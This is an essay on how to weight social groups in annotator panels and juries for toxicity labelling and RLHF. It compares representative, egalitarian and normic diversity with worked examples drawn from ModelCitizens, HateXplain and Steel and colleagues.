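# Representative and egalitarian diversity in group-based labelling and decision systems

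## What the two notions mean

A decision-making panel may be a jury, a citizens' assembly, or a pool of annotators, the people who label text to train machine-learning models. Whoever sets up the panel must decide how much each social group should count. Under representative diversity, groups count in proportion to their size in some wider population, while under egalitarian diversity they count equally, whatever their size. Both rules produce the same panel when the groups are equally large, and the panels differ more as one group gets smaller.

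Suppose a platform has to decide whether the sentence "All asians love kung fu movies" is toxic. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) put this sentence to annotators in the United States. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) counts a comment as toxic when it is rude, unreasonable or lacking in respect, and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. Some readers will see a clumsy remark about films, and others will see a stereotype they have heard all their lives. The platform could ask ten people drawn at random from the country's adults, but they might include no Asian Americans. It could instead pick five Asian Americans and five others, or ask only Asian Americans because the sentence is about them.

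### How many labels become one

The usual procedure for building a moderation model runs as follows:

1. The developer collects posts and writes instructions that say what the labels mean.
2. The developer recruits a pool of annotators, often through a crowdsourcing site, and sends each post to a few of them.
3. Each annotator picks a label.
4. A rule turns the several labels into one. This step is aggregation, and the commonest rule is majority vote.
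5. The model trains on the single label and learns to predict it for new posts.

Chatbots go through a similar process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a version in which annotators rank possible answers, and the developer aggregates the rankings and uses them to train a second model that scores answers. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores.

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that most end up with one label per post. The makers of 48 datasets used a simple majority. Others called in extra annotators (27 datasets), held meetings to resolve disputes (eight), or discarded the posts on which annotators disagreed (nine). According to the survey, majority voting assumes that a true label exists and is worth having, and that agreement among annotators reveals it. These assumptions are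 reasonable for a photograph of a cat but much less secure for a remark about kung fu films.

Disagreement is also common. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. After a majority vote, a post that divided its annotators two to one carries the same label as a post on which all three agreed.

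Some of these splits surely come from carelessness. But the annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, which allows a partial check. On posts where the labels split between hate speech and offensive, the highlights of annotators who chose different labels overlapped by an average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. The annotators who disagreed seem to have focused on much the same words but judged them differently. HateXplain does not record who the annotators were, so it cannot show whether these differences in judgment follow social groups or only individual temperament.

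ModelCitizens does allow that comparison. Each post in it mentions one of eight groups, and Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings per post, half from members of that group and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic. Adding members of the targeted group to a panel therefore does not always make the panel stricter.

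When groups differ like this, the majority label depends partly on who was in the annotator pool. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups judged some items unsafe that the majority labelled safe. The groups closest to the majority view were women, white people, graduates and Gen Z, each the largest group in its category. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. It is often impossible to check whether this is true of a given dataset, because 78 of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues include no information on annotator demographics.

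### Attribute, focal group and reference population

A natural response is to ask for a more diverse panel. Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, observe that people often present diversity as a solution to ethical problems in AI but seldom say what they mean by it. The clearest vocabulary comes from *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018), which uses three preliminary terms.

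An attribute is a trait relevant to the purpose at hand, such as religion or gender, divided into non-overlapping categories. The focal group is the set of people whose diversity is being assessed. The reference population is the wider population that the focal group is compared with.

Each term requires a choice. People do not always fit into mutually exclusive categories. Goyal and colleagues compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither, and had to place anyone who was both in just one pool. The focal group could be the whole pool of annotators or only the three who see a particular post, and even if the pool is well mixed, those three can all come from the same group. The reference population could be the country's adults, a platform's users, or the people those users talk about. Steel and colleagues give the example of an engineering department whose staff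 may match recent engineering PhDs in gender but not the university's undergraduates.

### One crowd, three answers

In April 2017 about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs, attended the parade and street festival in Vancouver for Vaisakhi, a harvest and New Year celebration. Was the crowd diverse? Steel and colleagues offer three answers, all of them about religion:

- No, because nearly everyone belonged to one religion. This is egalitarian diversity: a group is diverse to the extent that its members are spread evenly over the categories.
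- Yes, because the main Sikh sects of North America were there in proportion. This is representative diversity: a group is diverse to the extent that its mix of categories is similar to the mix in the reference population.
- Yes, because most of those present were not Christians, unlike most Canadians. This is normic diversity: a group is diverse to the extent that few of its members belong to the category that passes for the norm in the reference population.

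Whether the crowd is representative depends heavily on the reference population, here the Sikhs of North America, and on the categories, here sects. The same crowd would be unrepresentative of all Canadians if the categories were religions.

The egalitarian notion has the longest technical history of the three. The sociologist Jay Teachman, Teachman (1980), in *Analysis of Population Diversity*, defined diversity as the way a population is distributed between homogeneity and heterogeneity on one or more variables. Steel and colleagues take from him three properties that a measure of diversity ought to have when the attribute has *n* categories:

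1. Diversity is lowest when everyone falls in a single category.
2. Diversity is highest when each category holds 1/*n* of the group.
3. If two groups are each spread evenly over the categories present in them, the group with more categories is the more diverse.

By the third property, a group with equal numbers of Buddhists, Christians, Hindus and Muslims is more diverse than one with equal numbers of Jews, Muslims and Sikhs. All three properties concern only the group's own members, so Steel and colleagues call egalitarian diversity a "within group" concept. Representative and normic diversity are "comparative" because they require a reference population.

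Even an equal-shares panel needs an outside source for its list of groups. Steel and colleagues describe a hybrid in which the reference population supplies the categories and each category gets the same number of places. The result depends on how finely the list divides people. ModelCitizens, for instance, treats Latino and Mexican as two of its eight groups, so a panel with equal places for all eight would give two shares to people who would get one under a coarser list. A proportional panel does not have this problem, because splitting a group in two also splits its population share.

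Unlike the other two notions, normic diversity depends on a norm, which may be the largest category or the one with the most status. In a society where women slightly outnumber men but men hold the power, a committee of women is diverse in the normic sense. So a group whose members are all alike on the attribute can have the highest possible normic diversity and the lowest possible egalitarian diversity. Even one person can be diverse in the normic sense, and Steel and colleagues found published articles about "diverse scientists" and "diverse students" that use the word this way. A moderation panel made up only of the people a post targets is diverse only in the normic sense.

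### The same panels on each notion

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a population of four ethnic groups with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, and three panels, G1, G2 and G3. A fourth panel with the same shares as the population can be added for comparison. The simplest way to score a panel is to add up the absolute differences between each group's share of the panel and its target share. A score of zero is a perfect match. Researchers also use more refined indices.

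| Panel | Share of each group (%) | Total gap from equal shares (points) | Total gap from population shares (points) | Members outside the largest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| G2 | 60, 20, 20, 0 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| G3 | 0, 20, 20, 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Copy of the population | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

G2 and G3 have identical egalitarian scores because the score does not depend on which group has 60 per cent of the panel and which has nobody. On the representative notion, G2 differs from the population by 40 points and G3 by 80. The preprint ranks G3 as more representative than G2, but the calculation gives the opposite order. If the largest group is also the one that has historically held power, G3 is the most diverse panel in the normic sense, although it excludes two-fifths of the population.

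G1 has equal shares, but it matches the population more closely than G2 does, because G2 gives the largest group more than its share of the population and leaves one group out. A panel can do badly on both notions, in which case a change may improve it on both.

### When the two notions agree

Steel and colleagues note that when an attribute has two categories, egalitarian and representative diversity coincide only if each category makes up half of the reference population. More generally, matching the population's proportions gives equal shares only if all the groups are the same size. Discussions of gender in science and engineering usually assume two categories of roughly equal size, so people can argue for "gender diversity" there without saying which notion they hold, which they generally cannot do for religion or ethnicity.

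Even when groups differ in size, the two notions conflict over only part of the range. Suppose one group makes up 10 per cent of a population and the other 90, and a panel of 100 people has two members of the smaller group. Raising that number to ten improves the panel on both notions. From ten to 50, each additional member brings the panel closer to equal shares but further from the population's proportions. Beyond 50, each addition makes the panel worse on both. So a critic who complains that a panel has hardly anyone from a minority could hold either notion. The range of conflict, here ten to 50, widens as the smaller group's share of the population shrinks.

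### Who is present and how much they count

These definitions all concern the composition of the focal group. A label also depends on group weight, which is each group's share of influence on the aggregated result. Coyne treats selecting annotators and aggregating their judgments as separate design decisions, and the two can have opposing effects.

Under majority vote, a group's influence can differ from its share of the annotators, even though each annotator has one vote. On a panel of 60 people from one group and 40 from another, if the members of each group always agree with one another, the 40 never change a label. They can affect the result only when the larger group is divided.

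A panel can be proportional in its composition but egalitarian in its weighting, or the other way round. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population. A developer could recruit 90 people from the larger group and ten from the smaller, average the ratings within each group, and then take the midpoint of the two averages. Each member of the smaller group would then count nine times as much as a member of the larger one. Alternatively, the developer could recruit 50 people from each group, to learn the smaller group's views with some precision, and then reweight the results to 90 and 10.

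ModelCitizens shows that a dataset can include two groups equally and still give one of them all the weight. Half the ratings for each post come from the targeted group and half from outsiders, but Suvarna and colleagues use only the targeted group's ratings as the correct answers when they train and test their models. They also trained the same base model on each set of labels. Its accuracy was 75.2% with the targeted group's labels, 72.3% with the outsiders' labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. The first model had an advantage because the test uses the targeted group's labels as the correct answers, and its lead over the majority-vote model is only about two of the 669 test posts. The comparison shows that outsiders' labels are a somewhat poorer guide to what members think, but it can't show whose labels ought to count, because the researchers chose the targeted group's labels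 as the standard before they ran the test.

Confusing a pool's composition with the weight given to each group's judgments can also waste the effort of recruitment. Coyne calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences. This is a looser standard than equal shares, and a pool might meet it with a single person from each group. Coyne considers it self-defeating to choose annotators to capture the different harms people experience and then average their judgments away. If a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, some further weighting by group may be appropriate, depending on what the developer wants the annotations for.

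One difficulty with weighting by group is that members of a group rarely share one opinion. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur aimed at their own community. Some members of those communities have reclaimed these slurs as friendly or proud terms. Agreement within the communities ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The samples were tiny and came from networks of AI researchers, so the figures do not describe the communities at large. Still, such low agreement suggests that a panel with three places for a group could reach a different label if three other members filled them.

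## The arguments for counting groups by size and for counting them equally

The simplest argument for representative diversity is that a panel should count people rather than groups. Each person counts the same, and a group has influence in proportion to its size only because its members' equal shares add up. Disagreement among a group's members is a reason to doubt that a panel should count groups at all.

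### The equal standing of persons

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Everyone who has to live with a decision has an equal claim to a say in it.
2. A platform's rule on toxic posts applies to all its users, who cannot all sit on the panel.
3. On a random or proportional panel, every user has the same chance of a seat, and every member stands in for the same number of users.

It follows that a proportional panel treats users as equals, while an equal-shares panel favours the members of small groups.

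Coyne applies similar reasoning to chatbots. A developer can treat annotators' judgments as evidence, because they are likely to be right, or as authoritative, because of who the annotators are. No single crowdworker has authority over the public, but a group of them might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if they are selected randomly or representatively and the developer consents to the arrangement. Because the annotators are not elected, their only claim to authority is that they resemble the public.

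Equal standing is also a reason not to give more say to the well informed. The philosopher Van Bouwel argues that taking political rights from people who lack social-scientific knowledge is untenable, even if the only aim is better-informed decisions, because excluding people loses the knowledge they do have. A weaker form of this worry applies to any panel that gives some members extra weight for what they know.

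Democratic institutions do not always follow population, however. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) contrasts opinion polling with the US Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population. The states have fixed borders and their own governments, and they agreed to this arrangement. The Senate is a precedent for equal shares in general, but a poor one for a panel of annotators, because ethnic and religious groups on a platform have made no comparable agreement.

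The usual reply to the argument from equal standing is that proportional representation gives small groups a say in name only. Steel and colleagues write that in a heavily skewed population, a strictly representative panel is likely to drown out minority perspectives and can look like "abject tokenism" to anyone who holds another notion of diversity. Stinson and Vlaad write that in technology companies, a token employee without allies or power changes little, may help the company deflect criticism, and may end up leaving the field.

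That harm arises among people who work together. Annotators who label posts alone at home avoid being talked over but can still be outvoted. Losing a vote is not unfair in itself, and Coyne notes that majority rule gives the losers some reason to accept the result, particularly when they can expect to win some of the many votes on other issues. But if the members of a religious minority of 2 per cent read posts about their religion differently from everyone else, they will lose every vote on the posts that matter most to them. The reply is therefore strong where opinions divide by group and the panel decides by majority vote, and much weaker elsewhere. Recording the percentage of annotators who chose each label would help a little, but the minority would still move that percentage by only two points.

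### False balance

Another argument for proportion is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge. Critics of climate journalism complain that reporters give sceptics as much attention as mainstream climate scientists. Equal attention misleads the audience by suggesting that the evidence supports both views equally, and coverage in proportion to scientific opinion avoids this. Steel and colleagues use the case to show that representative diversity can have an epistemic justification. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga extend it to expert panels, where equal shares could over-represent unfounded outlier views.

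The argument holds only when the evidence causes the skew, as Steel and colleagues note. It also depends on using the right reference population. Sceptics make up a larger share of the general public than of climate scientists, so coverage in proportion to public opinion would bring back some of the false balance.

The argument from false balance therefore does not carry over from views to social groups. Sikhs are a small share of Canada's population because of where people have migrated and been born, and that share is no evidence of how well they judge a post. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make a similar distinction in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They suggest that when an AI system presents competing views to its users, an even balance may suit views that are equally justified, and a proportional selection may suit a question on which there is a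 justified consensus. Someone who cites false balance against giving a minority half the seats on a panel would have to show that the minority's judgments are less reliable.

A related argument does apply to social groups. Suppose a label is meant to show what share of users find a post offensive. One group makes up 10% of users, and 80% of its members are offended, compared with 20% of everyone else. The true figure is 26%, but weighting the two groups equally gives 50%. Coyne treats this as gathering evidence about a community's views, for which the default method is proportional sampling. Equal weighting would be as much of a mistake here as in an election poll.

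### Who draws the groups

The third argument for proportional weighting is that it prevents whoever writes the list of groups from manipulating the outcome merely by relabelling people. Under equal weighting, splitting a group in two gives it two shares instead of one. This is a real risk because there is no natural place to stop dividing groups. Stinson and Vlaad point out that a small start-up may not have enough employees to cover even the groups that civil rights law protects.

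Proportional counting has its own weakness, because its targets depend on the choice of reference population. Stinson and Vlaad consider what "too few" could mean in the complaint that too few women work in AI. It could mean less than 52%, if the reference population is the general public, or less than 37%, if it is computer science graduates in the year when women's share of them was highest. On the egalitarian notion, with two genders, it would mean less than 50%. The two proportional targets are 15 points apart, while the egalitarian target is within two points of one of them. Although proportional counting prevents an organiser from gaining by redrawing the groups, the organiser can still gain a good deal by choosing the reference population.

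A purely random sample needs no list of groups, but a small sample may include nobody from a small group. If the organiser sets quotas to prevent this, someone has to decide which traits they cover, and a panel of a dozen people can match the population on only a few traits at once. Proportional weighting makes it harmless to split a group within a trait, but it does not determine which traits matter.

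### Equal participation

According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, the ethical case for egalitarian diversity starts from an ideal of equal participation. The argument is that people take part in public life as members of groups as well as individuals, and that a group the others can always outvote does not take part on equal terms. On this view, each group should have the same share of influence.

The obvious objection to counting groups equally is that it gives individuals unequal influence. If two groups have equal weight and one makes up 1% of the population, each of its members has 99 times as much influence as a member of the other. Defenders of equal shares have to explain why this isn't simply unequal treatment.

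One possible defence of counting groups equally draws on the distinction between formal and substantive equality. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks illustrates it with the novelist Anatole France's joke that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Formal equality applies one rule to everybody regardless of their circumstances. Substantive equality concerns how people stand in relation to one another. On one substantive account, which Hicks takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, the aim is to replace social hierarchies with relations between equals. A defender could say that one vote per person is formal equality, and that a group others have long shut out may need more than that.

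This is a reasonable defence of extra weight for people at the bottom of a hierarchy, but not of equal shares for all groups. An equal-shares rule for income bands would give extra weight to the very rich, because they are a small group, and nothing in Anderson's ideal supports that.

### A wider range of hypotheses

The epistemic case for egalitarian diversity has attracted more philosophical work. In outline:

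1. What people know and notice depends partly on their place in society.
2. Members of different social groups occupy different places.
3. A panel that draws on more of these places considers more possibilities and catches more mistaken assumptions.
4. So the panel's members should be spread evenly over the groups.

Steel and colleagues trace versions of this idea through the philosophy of science. Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community does better if some members pursue theories that currently look second best, because new evidence may favour those theories later. Helen Longino argued that unjustified assumptions are less likely to escape criticism in a community with varied values. Miriam Solomon looked at the influences other than evidence that draw scientists towards a theory, and held that an even spread of them is good for science.

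Of these, only Solomon's claim is explicitly about an even spread. Longino's own position, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, is more guarded. She describes her requirement as a duty of inclusion and adds that it does not entitle every individual to equal authority on every matter. She also wants discussion to prevent any set of assumptions from dominating simply because it is common, which is a reason not to weight groups by size alone. Her view supports including small groups and taking their criticism seriously, but it does not set a particular share for them.

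The step from the third premise to the conclusion has the same gap. A wider range of hypotheses requires every group to be present, but it requires equal shares only if every group has about the same amount to add and a group's tenth member adds about as much as its first. Neither condition is likely to hold. When the task is to find harms that others have overlooked, one person who sees the problem may be enough, as long as the rest of the panel listens.

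#### The Hong and Page model

People often cite a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) in support of diversity. As Steel and colleagues describe it, each agent in the model has a way of representing the possible solutions to a problem, called a perspective, and a way of searching through them, called a heuristic. An agent's ability is the expected value of the solutions it reaches alone. In a team, the first agent improves the solution until it gets stuck, the next one takes over from that point, and the process ends when no agent can find anything better. Under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a varied pool does better than a team of the best individual performers, because when one member gets stuck, another is more likely to find an improvement.

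Hong and Page's result depends on assumptions that limit how far it applies to a panel of annotators. Their agents all score solutions in the same way, so any agent can recognise an improvement. People who disagree about whether a remark is toxic have no such shared score, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga concede that the benefits of diversity become hard even to define when people cannot agree on a measure of performance. The agents also build on each other's work, so a good answer found by one agent is kept. Annotators usually work separately, and a majority vote would discard a good answer that only one of them gave. Finally, the result concerns differences in method, which Hong and Page distinguish from "identity diversity", meaning differences in traits like gender and race.

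Even if its assumptions are accepted, the model gives no reason to prefer equal shares to proportional ones. Steel and colleagues classify it as egalitarian, on the ground that the heuristics in a large random team tend towards an even spread. But a large random team matches the pool it is drawn from, so its heuristics are evenly spread only if the pool's are. A team drawn from an uneven pool would be representative instead. The model compares a varied team with a highly able one and does not address how to divide places between a large group and a small one.

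#### Different people, different knowledge?

The argument also assumes that people from different social groups bring different knowledge to the task. In *Hidden Figures*, Peters distinguishes demographic diversity from cognitive diversity, meaning task-relevant differences in information, experience or thinking style. The two often occur together, but not always. A team of chemists with mixed political views may have no more relevant knowledge than a team of chemists who are all liberals.

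Cowgill and colleagues (2020) had engineers write programs to predict people's performance in mathematics, and found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga reasonably object that the experiment left little room for anyone's background to matter, because the engineers worked alone and the experimenters had already fixed the prediction task, the measure of error and the input variables, whose names they obscured. But many annotators also work alone under fixed instructions, so the objection does not show that a mixed pool of annotators will do better. Background seems more likely to matter in judging toxicity than in predicting mathematics scores. In ModelCitizens, the dataset by Suvarna and colleagues, members of a targeted group and outsiders disagreed on more than a quarter of posts. Group membership clearly makes some difference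 there, though it is harder to tell whether the difference is in knowledge or in attitude.

Demographic variety may help even when people do not differ in knowledge. Peters reports a jury study in which white jurors on racially mixed panels raised more new facts about the case and made fewer errors than those on all-white panels. One explanation is that people who expect disagreement think more carefully. But in a study of 97 diverse teams, members expected women to be better at emotional tasks and men to be better at mathematics. Where these expectations were inaccurate, the wrong people gained influence and discussion made the team's performance worse. These effects depend on people meeting or expecting to meet, so this reason for diversity does not apply to annotators who never communicate. Fazelpour and Fleisher stress that the epistemic benefits of disagreement come from interaction,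 and that better ways of aggregating separate judgments cannot replace it.

#### Which perspectives deserve a place

Freedman (2009) objects that objectivity, in Longino's sense, amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context, so Longino's reason for wanting diversity is political. If Freedman is right, the argument from knowledge is ultimately another ethical argument about who is entitled to take part.

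The other objection is that the argument includes too many people. Hicks points out that Longino's criteria do not single out marginalised groups, and seem to require scientists to cultivate racist colleagues too, as another source of criticism. An annotator pool with equal places for every political outlook would likewise reserve places for white supremacists, which could mean having them label hate speech. Longino's defenders usually answer that racist scientists forfeit their place because they fail to respond to criticism. Hicks thinks this misses the point, because racist science would be objectionable even if its practitioners answered every critic. Hicks would instead exclude them on moral grounds, for opposing equality between people. The objection shows that an equal-shares rule does not determine which groups get a share, so someone has to decide which differences deserve a place.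 Hicks decides this by relying on a view about who dominates whom.

### Extra weight for some small groups

Normic diversity brings that view into the open. Its epistemic support comes from standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy. Fazelpour and Fleisher summarise it in three claims:

- What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
- A standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people achieve together by reflecting on a form of oppression and resisting it.
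- The standpoint of a marginalised group can give those who hold it better knowledge of certain subjects.

Because of its third claim, standpoint theory is not a case for equal shares, even though its first claim is also the first premise of the argument for a wider range of hypotheses. Steel and colleagues give the example of an expert panel on sexual harassment in a field that white men dominate. According to standpoint theory, a group of women, especially one that includes minority women, is more likely to produce effective proposals than a group of white men. If so, there is no particular reason to make the panel half men and half women.

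The same confusion can lead people to misread evidence. In a review of workplace research, Joshi and Roh (2009) reported that added gender diversity was more likely to cause problems, such as discord, in mostly male settings than in balanced ones, and that ethnic diversity followed a similar pattern in mostly white settings. They concluded that balance reduces these problems, which would predict the same difficulties when a few men join a group of women. Steel and colleagues object that the data cannot support this prediction because the homogeneous groups studied were also made up of socially dominant people, so either homogeneity or dominance could explain the result.

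How someone would count a small but powerful group shows which kind of reason they are relying on. An egalitarian reason gives the very rich the same share as any other income band, while a normic reason, based on exclusion or abuse, gives them nothing extra. Normic reasons also depend on the subject. Sikhs may be unusually good at spotting abuse of Sikhs, but this gives them no special insight into abuse of wheelchair users. An equal share for every group on every post would therefore often give extra weight to people with no relevant advantage. Standpoint theory also doesn't imply that shares should be equal. Depending on how large the advantage is, it could justify slightly more weight or every seat on the panel.

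Standpoint theory's second claim is a problem for anyone who recruits by demographic category. Belonging to a group makes it easier to achieve the group's standpoint but does not guarantee it, and outsiders can achieve it too. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that adding annotators from a marginalised group may bring none of the expected insight if they have had no chance to develop it, while giving the developer false confidence. They suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups. This could well improve the panel's expertise, but it weakens any claim that the panel represents the community, since activists may see things differently from the people they speak for. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also note that moderating and annotating hateful content harms mental health, and that the harm may be greater for people who are the targets of the abuse.

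### Dialects, slurs and training examples

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga examine machine learning systems from the definition of the problem to the use of the outputs, and find reasons for different notions of diversity. When officials and the public discuss what a system should do, a representative panel may suit a representative democracy. But if the proposal is to predict which defendants will reoffend, they argue, Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities may need more representation than their population share, because the US criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. This is a normic reason, and it would not extend to every small group.

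One argument for representative diversity comes from labelling. Hate speech in Spanish uses different terms in different countries, so it makes sense for people to label posts in their own dialect. The pool of annotators is then representative because its mix of dialects matches the mix in the posts. However, the groups do not vote on the same posts. A speaker of a rare dialect has a full say over posts in that dialect and no say over the others, so the size of each group determines only how many annotators the developer has to hire.

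The Portuguese word "bicha" shows why it matters to match raters to the posts they label. Bergman and colleagues explain that it means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. A pool of raters in proportion to the world's Portuguese speakers would be mostly Brazilian, and the Brazilians could outvote the Portuguese on whether a complaint about a post office queue is offensive. In this case the smaller group is right about its own posts because it knows its own language, not because it is oppressed.

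Some demeaning terms are so common that most people no longer notice them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest that likely targets may be better placed to identify these terms, and they consider a normic concept of diversity more suitable here. Their claim is about noticing demeaning terms, which is different from judging posts more strictly. In ModelCitizens, the targeted groups rated some kinds of posts as less toxic than outsiders did, and people who understand a community's humour may also be better at recognising what is harmless.

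#### Why proportional data can fail a small group

Diversity matters among the people who appear in the training data as well as among those who label it. If a group makes up 2% of a population, a proportional dataset of 10,000 posts contains 200 of theirs. The model then has few examples of how the group writes, and if training minimises the total number of errors, getting those 200 posts right reduces the total only slightly. If the finished model is 95% accurate on everyone else's posts and 60% accurate on the group's, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. Raising the group's figure to 90% would add only 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy might never notice the problem. Bergman and colleagues describe the same weakness in test data, where majority groups dominate the results and a small group may supply too few examples for a reliable measurement.

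Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that fairness conflicts here only with representative diversity, and that the conflict matters only if there was a good reason to want representative data. They use the same distinction to reconcile two lines of research. One found that diverse data reduces coverage of the range of cases a model will be applied to, and the other found that it improves coverage, because the researchers meant different things by diversity.

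The small group needs enough examples, which may be more or fewer than an equal share. The amount of content needed to cover a community's hate speech depends on how varied the community's language is and how far it differs from what the model has already learned. Bergman and colleagues observe that this amount does not necessarily correspond to the size of the community's population. A need for more examples also does not settle whose labels should count, because a developer could collect ten times a group's share of posts and still let a proportional panel label them.

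### Doubts about the three notions

The taxonomy does not cover everything that people mean by diversity. *Diversity is Having the Diversity* (2024) reports interviews with people who select applicants for a living. They used the word in three senses: representativeness, different perspectives, and "contextualising applications", or reading an application in the light of the applicant's circumstances. Only the first closely matches a notion in the taxonomy. The third is a way of judging individuals and implies no target mix. The study also gives another argument for proportional representation. If talent is equally distributed across groups, the most talented cohort should be representative, so a skewed cohort is a sign that the selection went wrong.

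Stinson and Vlaad use the taxonomy but question whether its notions describe achievable goals. Equal shares are hard to achieve when a trait is rare, and they know of no diversity initiative that aims to exclude the dominant group, as maximum normic diversity would require. They suggest treating both as directions to move in. This makes egalitarian diversity easier to accept but less useful for setting a group's weight, because it no longer provides a specific target. They also draw on intersectional feminism, which holds that forms of domination do not simply add up. What a Black woman faces is not the sum of what Black men and white women face, so a panel with the right number of women and the right number of Black people could still miss her experience. Steel and colleagues consider one attribute at a time for simplicity, so they do not address this problem.

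### What the label is supposed to report

Much of the disagreement comes down to what the annotators are there to do. Coyne recommends deciding this separately for each kind of question, and gives examples:

| Question | What the annotators provide | Suitable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | An extension of the developer's own preferences | People who judge as the developer would |
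| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority to decide | A random, representative sample |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence of community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the standards well |
| Is its advice about a drug dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise |

Under this scheme, a representative pool should label offensiveness, whereas Fazelpour and De-Arteaga would give the targets of hate speech a larger role. The two positions are compatible if the labels measure different things. One label might record how the community as a whole regards a post, and another whether the post does harm that most readers overlook. Many definitions in use do not specify which is meant. Goyal and colleagues call a comment toxic if it is likely to make someone leave a discussion, but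 a remark about Sikhs could drive away most Sikh readers and hardly anyone else. Whether it counts as toxic depends on who "someone" is, which the platform has to decide because theories of diversity do not settle it.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say they have no context-free way to resolve conflicts between the reasons for different notions of diversity. They advise debating proposed actions before values, because people with different values often support the same action. For example, supporters of proportional representation and supporters of equal shares can agree to recruit more members of any small group that is below its population share.

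The choice between counting groups by size and counting them equally also depends on facts that argument alone can't establish. Whether a marginalised group has better knowledge of a particular subject is an empirical question, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge, and so is how many of its members a panel needs before that knowledge affects the labels. How often the two rules produce different labels matters too. If a post gets the same label under any weighting, moderators don't need to decide which rule is right. The number of such posts depends on how much the groups disagree, how small the smallest group is, and how the panel turns its votes into a label.

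## What happens to the numbers when a group is small

Suppose a platform's users belong to four groups, A, B, C and D, which make up 60, 25, 14 and 1 per cent of the total. The probability that a member calls a particular comment toxic is 0.30 in A, 0.40 in B, 0.55 in C and 0.90 in D. The platform removes a comment when its score, a weighted average of the four probabilities, is above 0.5. In this made-up example, the smallest group disagrees most with the largest.

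Proportional weighting gives

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.14 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.366

and equal weighting gives

(0.30 + 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.90) ÷ 4 = 0.5375.

The comment stays up under the first rule and comes down under the second, although nobody's opinion has changed. The result also depends on the threshold. If the platform removed comments scoring above 0.3, or only those scoring above 0.6, both rules would give the same result for this comment.

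### When the two rules agree

The gap between the two scores follows a simple formula. Let K be the number of groups, *p* a group's share of the population and *x* its score.

1. The proportional score is the sum of *p* × *x* over the groups. The equal score is the sum of *x* divided by K.
2. The shares add up to 1, so the average share is 1/K.
3. The covariance between share and score is the average of the products *p* × *x*, minus the average share times the average score. That is the proportional score divided by K, minus the equal score divided by K.
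4. Multiplying by K gives: proportional score − equal score = K × covariance of group size and group score.

In the example the covariance is 0.0915 − 0.25 × 0.5375 = −0.042875, and four times this is −0.1715, which is the difference between 0.366 and 0.5375. (The covariance here divides by K, not by K − 1 as some software does.)

So the two rules give the same score whenever group size and score are uncorrelated, however strongly the groups disagree. Suppose A, C and D all scored the comment at 0.30 and B alone scored it at 0.90. Both rules would give 0.45, because B holds exactly a quarter of the population and would get a quarter of the weight either way.

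Survey statisticians face the same problem when they estimate an equally weighted average of group means. According to *Improved Small Domain Estimation via Compromise Regression Weights* (2020), the choice of weights can be especially useful for this estimate when sample sizes are "informative", meaning that they are associated with the group means.

With only two groups, the gap is (½ − *m*) times the difference between their scores, where *m* is the smaller group's share. A group of 10 per cent whose score differs from the other group's by 60 points therefore produces a gap of 0.4 × 60, or 24 points. If the group shrank to 1 per cent, the gap would be 0.49 × 60, or about 29 points. Most of the gap is already there at 10 per cent. Below that, far fewer people are available to speak for the group, and each of them has to carry much more weight.

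The covariance can also change sign from one comment to the next, since ModelCitizens showed that members of a targeted group are not always the stricter raters. A developer who compared the two rules' average scores over a whole dataset might find no difference, because the gaps cancel out, even if the rules gave many comments different labels. A more useful measure is the number of comments that the two rules put on different sides of the threshold.

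### Twelve seats

If the platform draws a jury of 12 users at random, the probability that the jury includes nobody from D is 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 0.89. Even C, with 14 per cent of users, is missing from about 16 per cent of such juries. The platform would have to draw 299 users for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of D.

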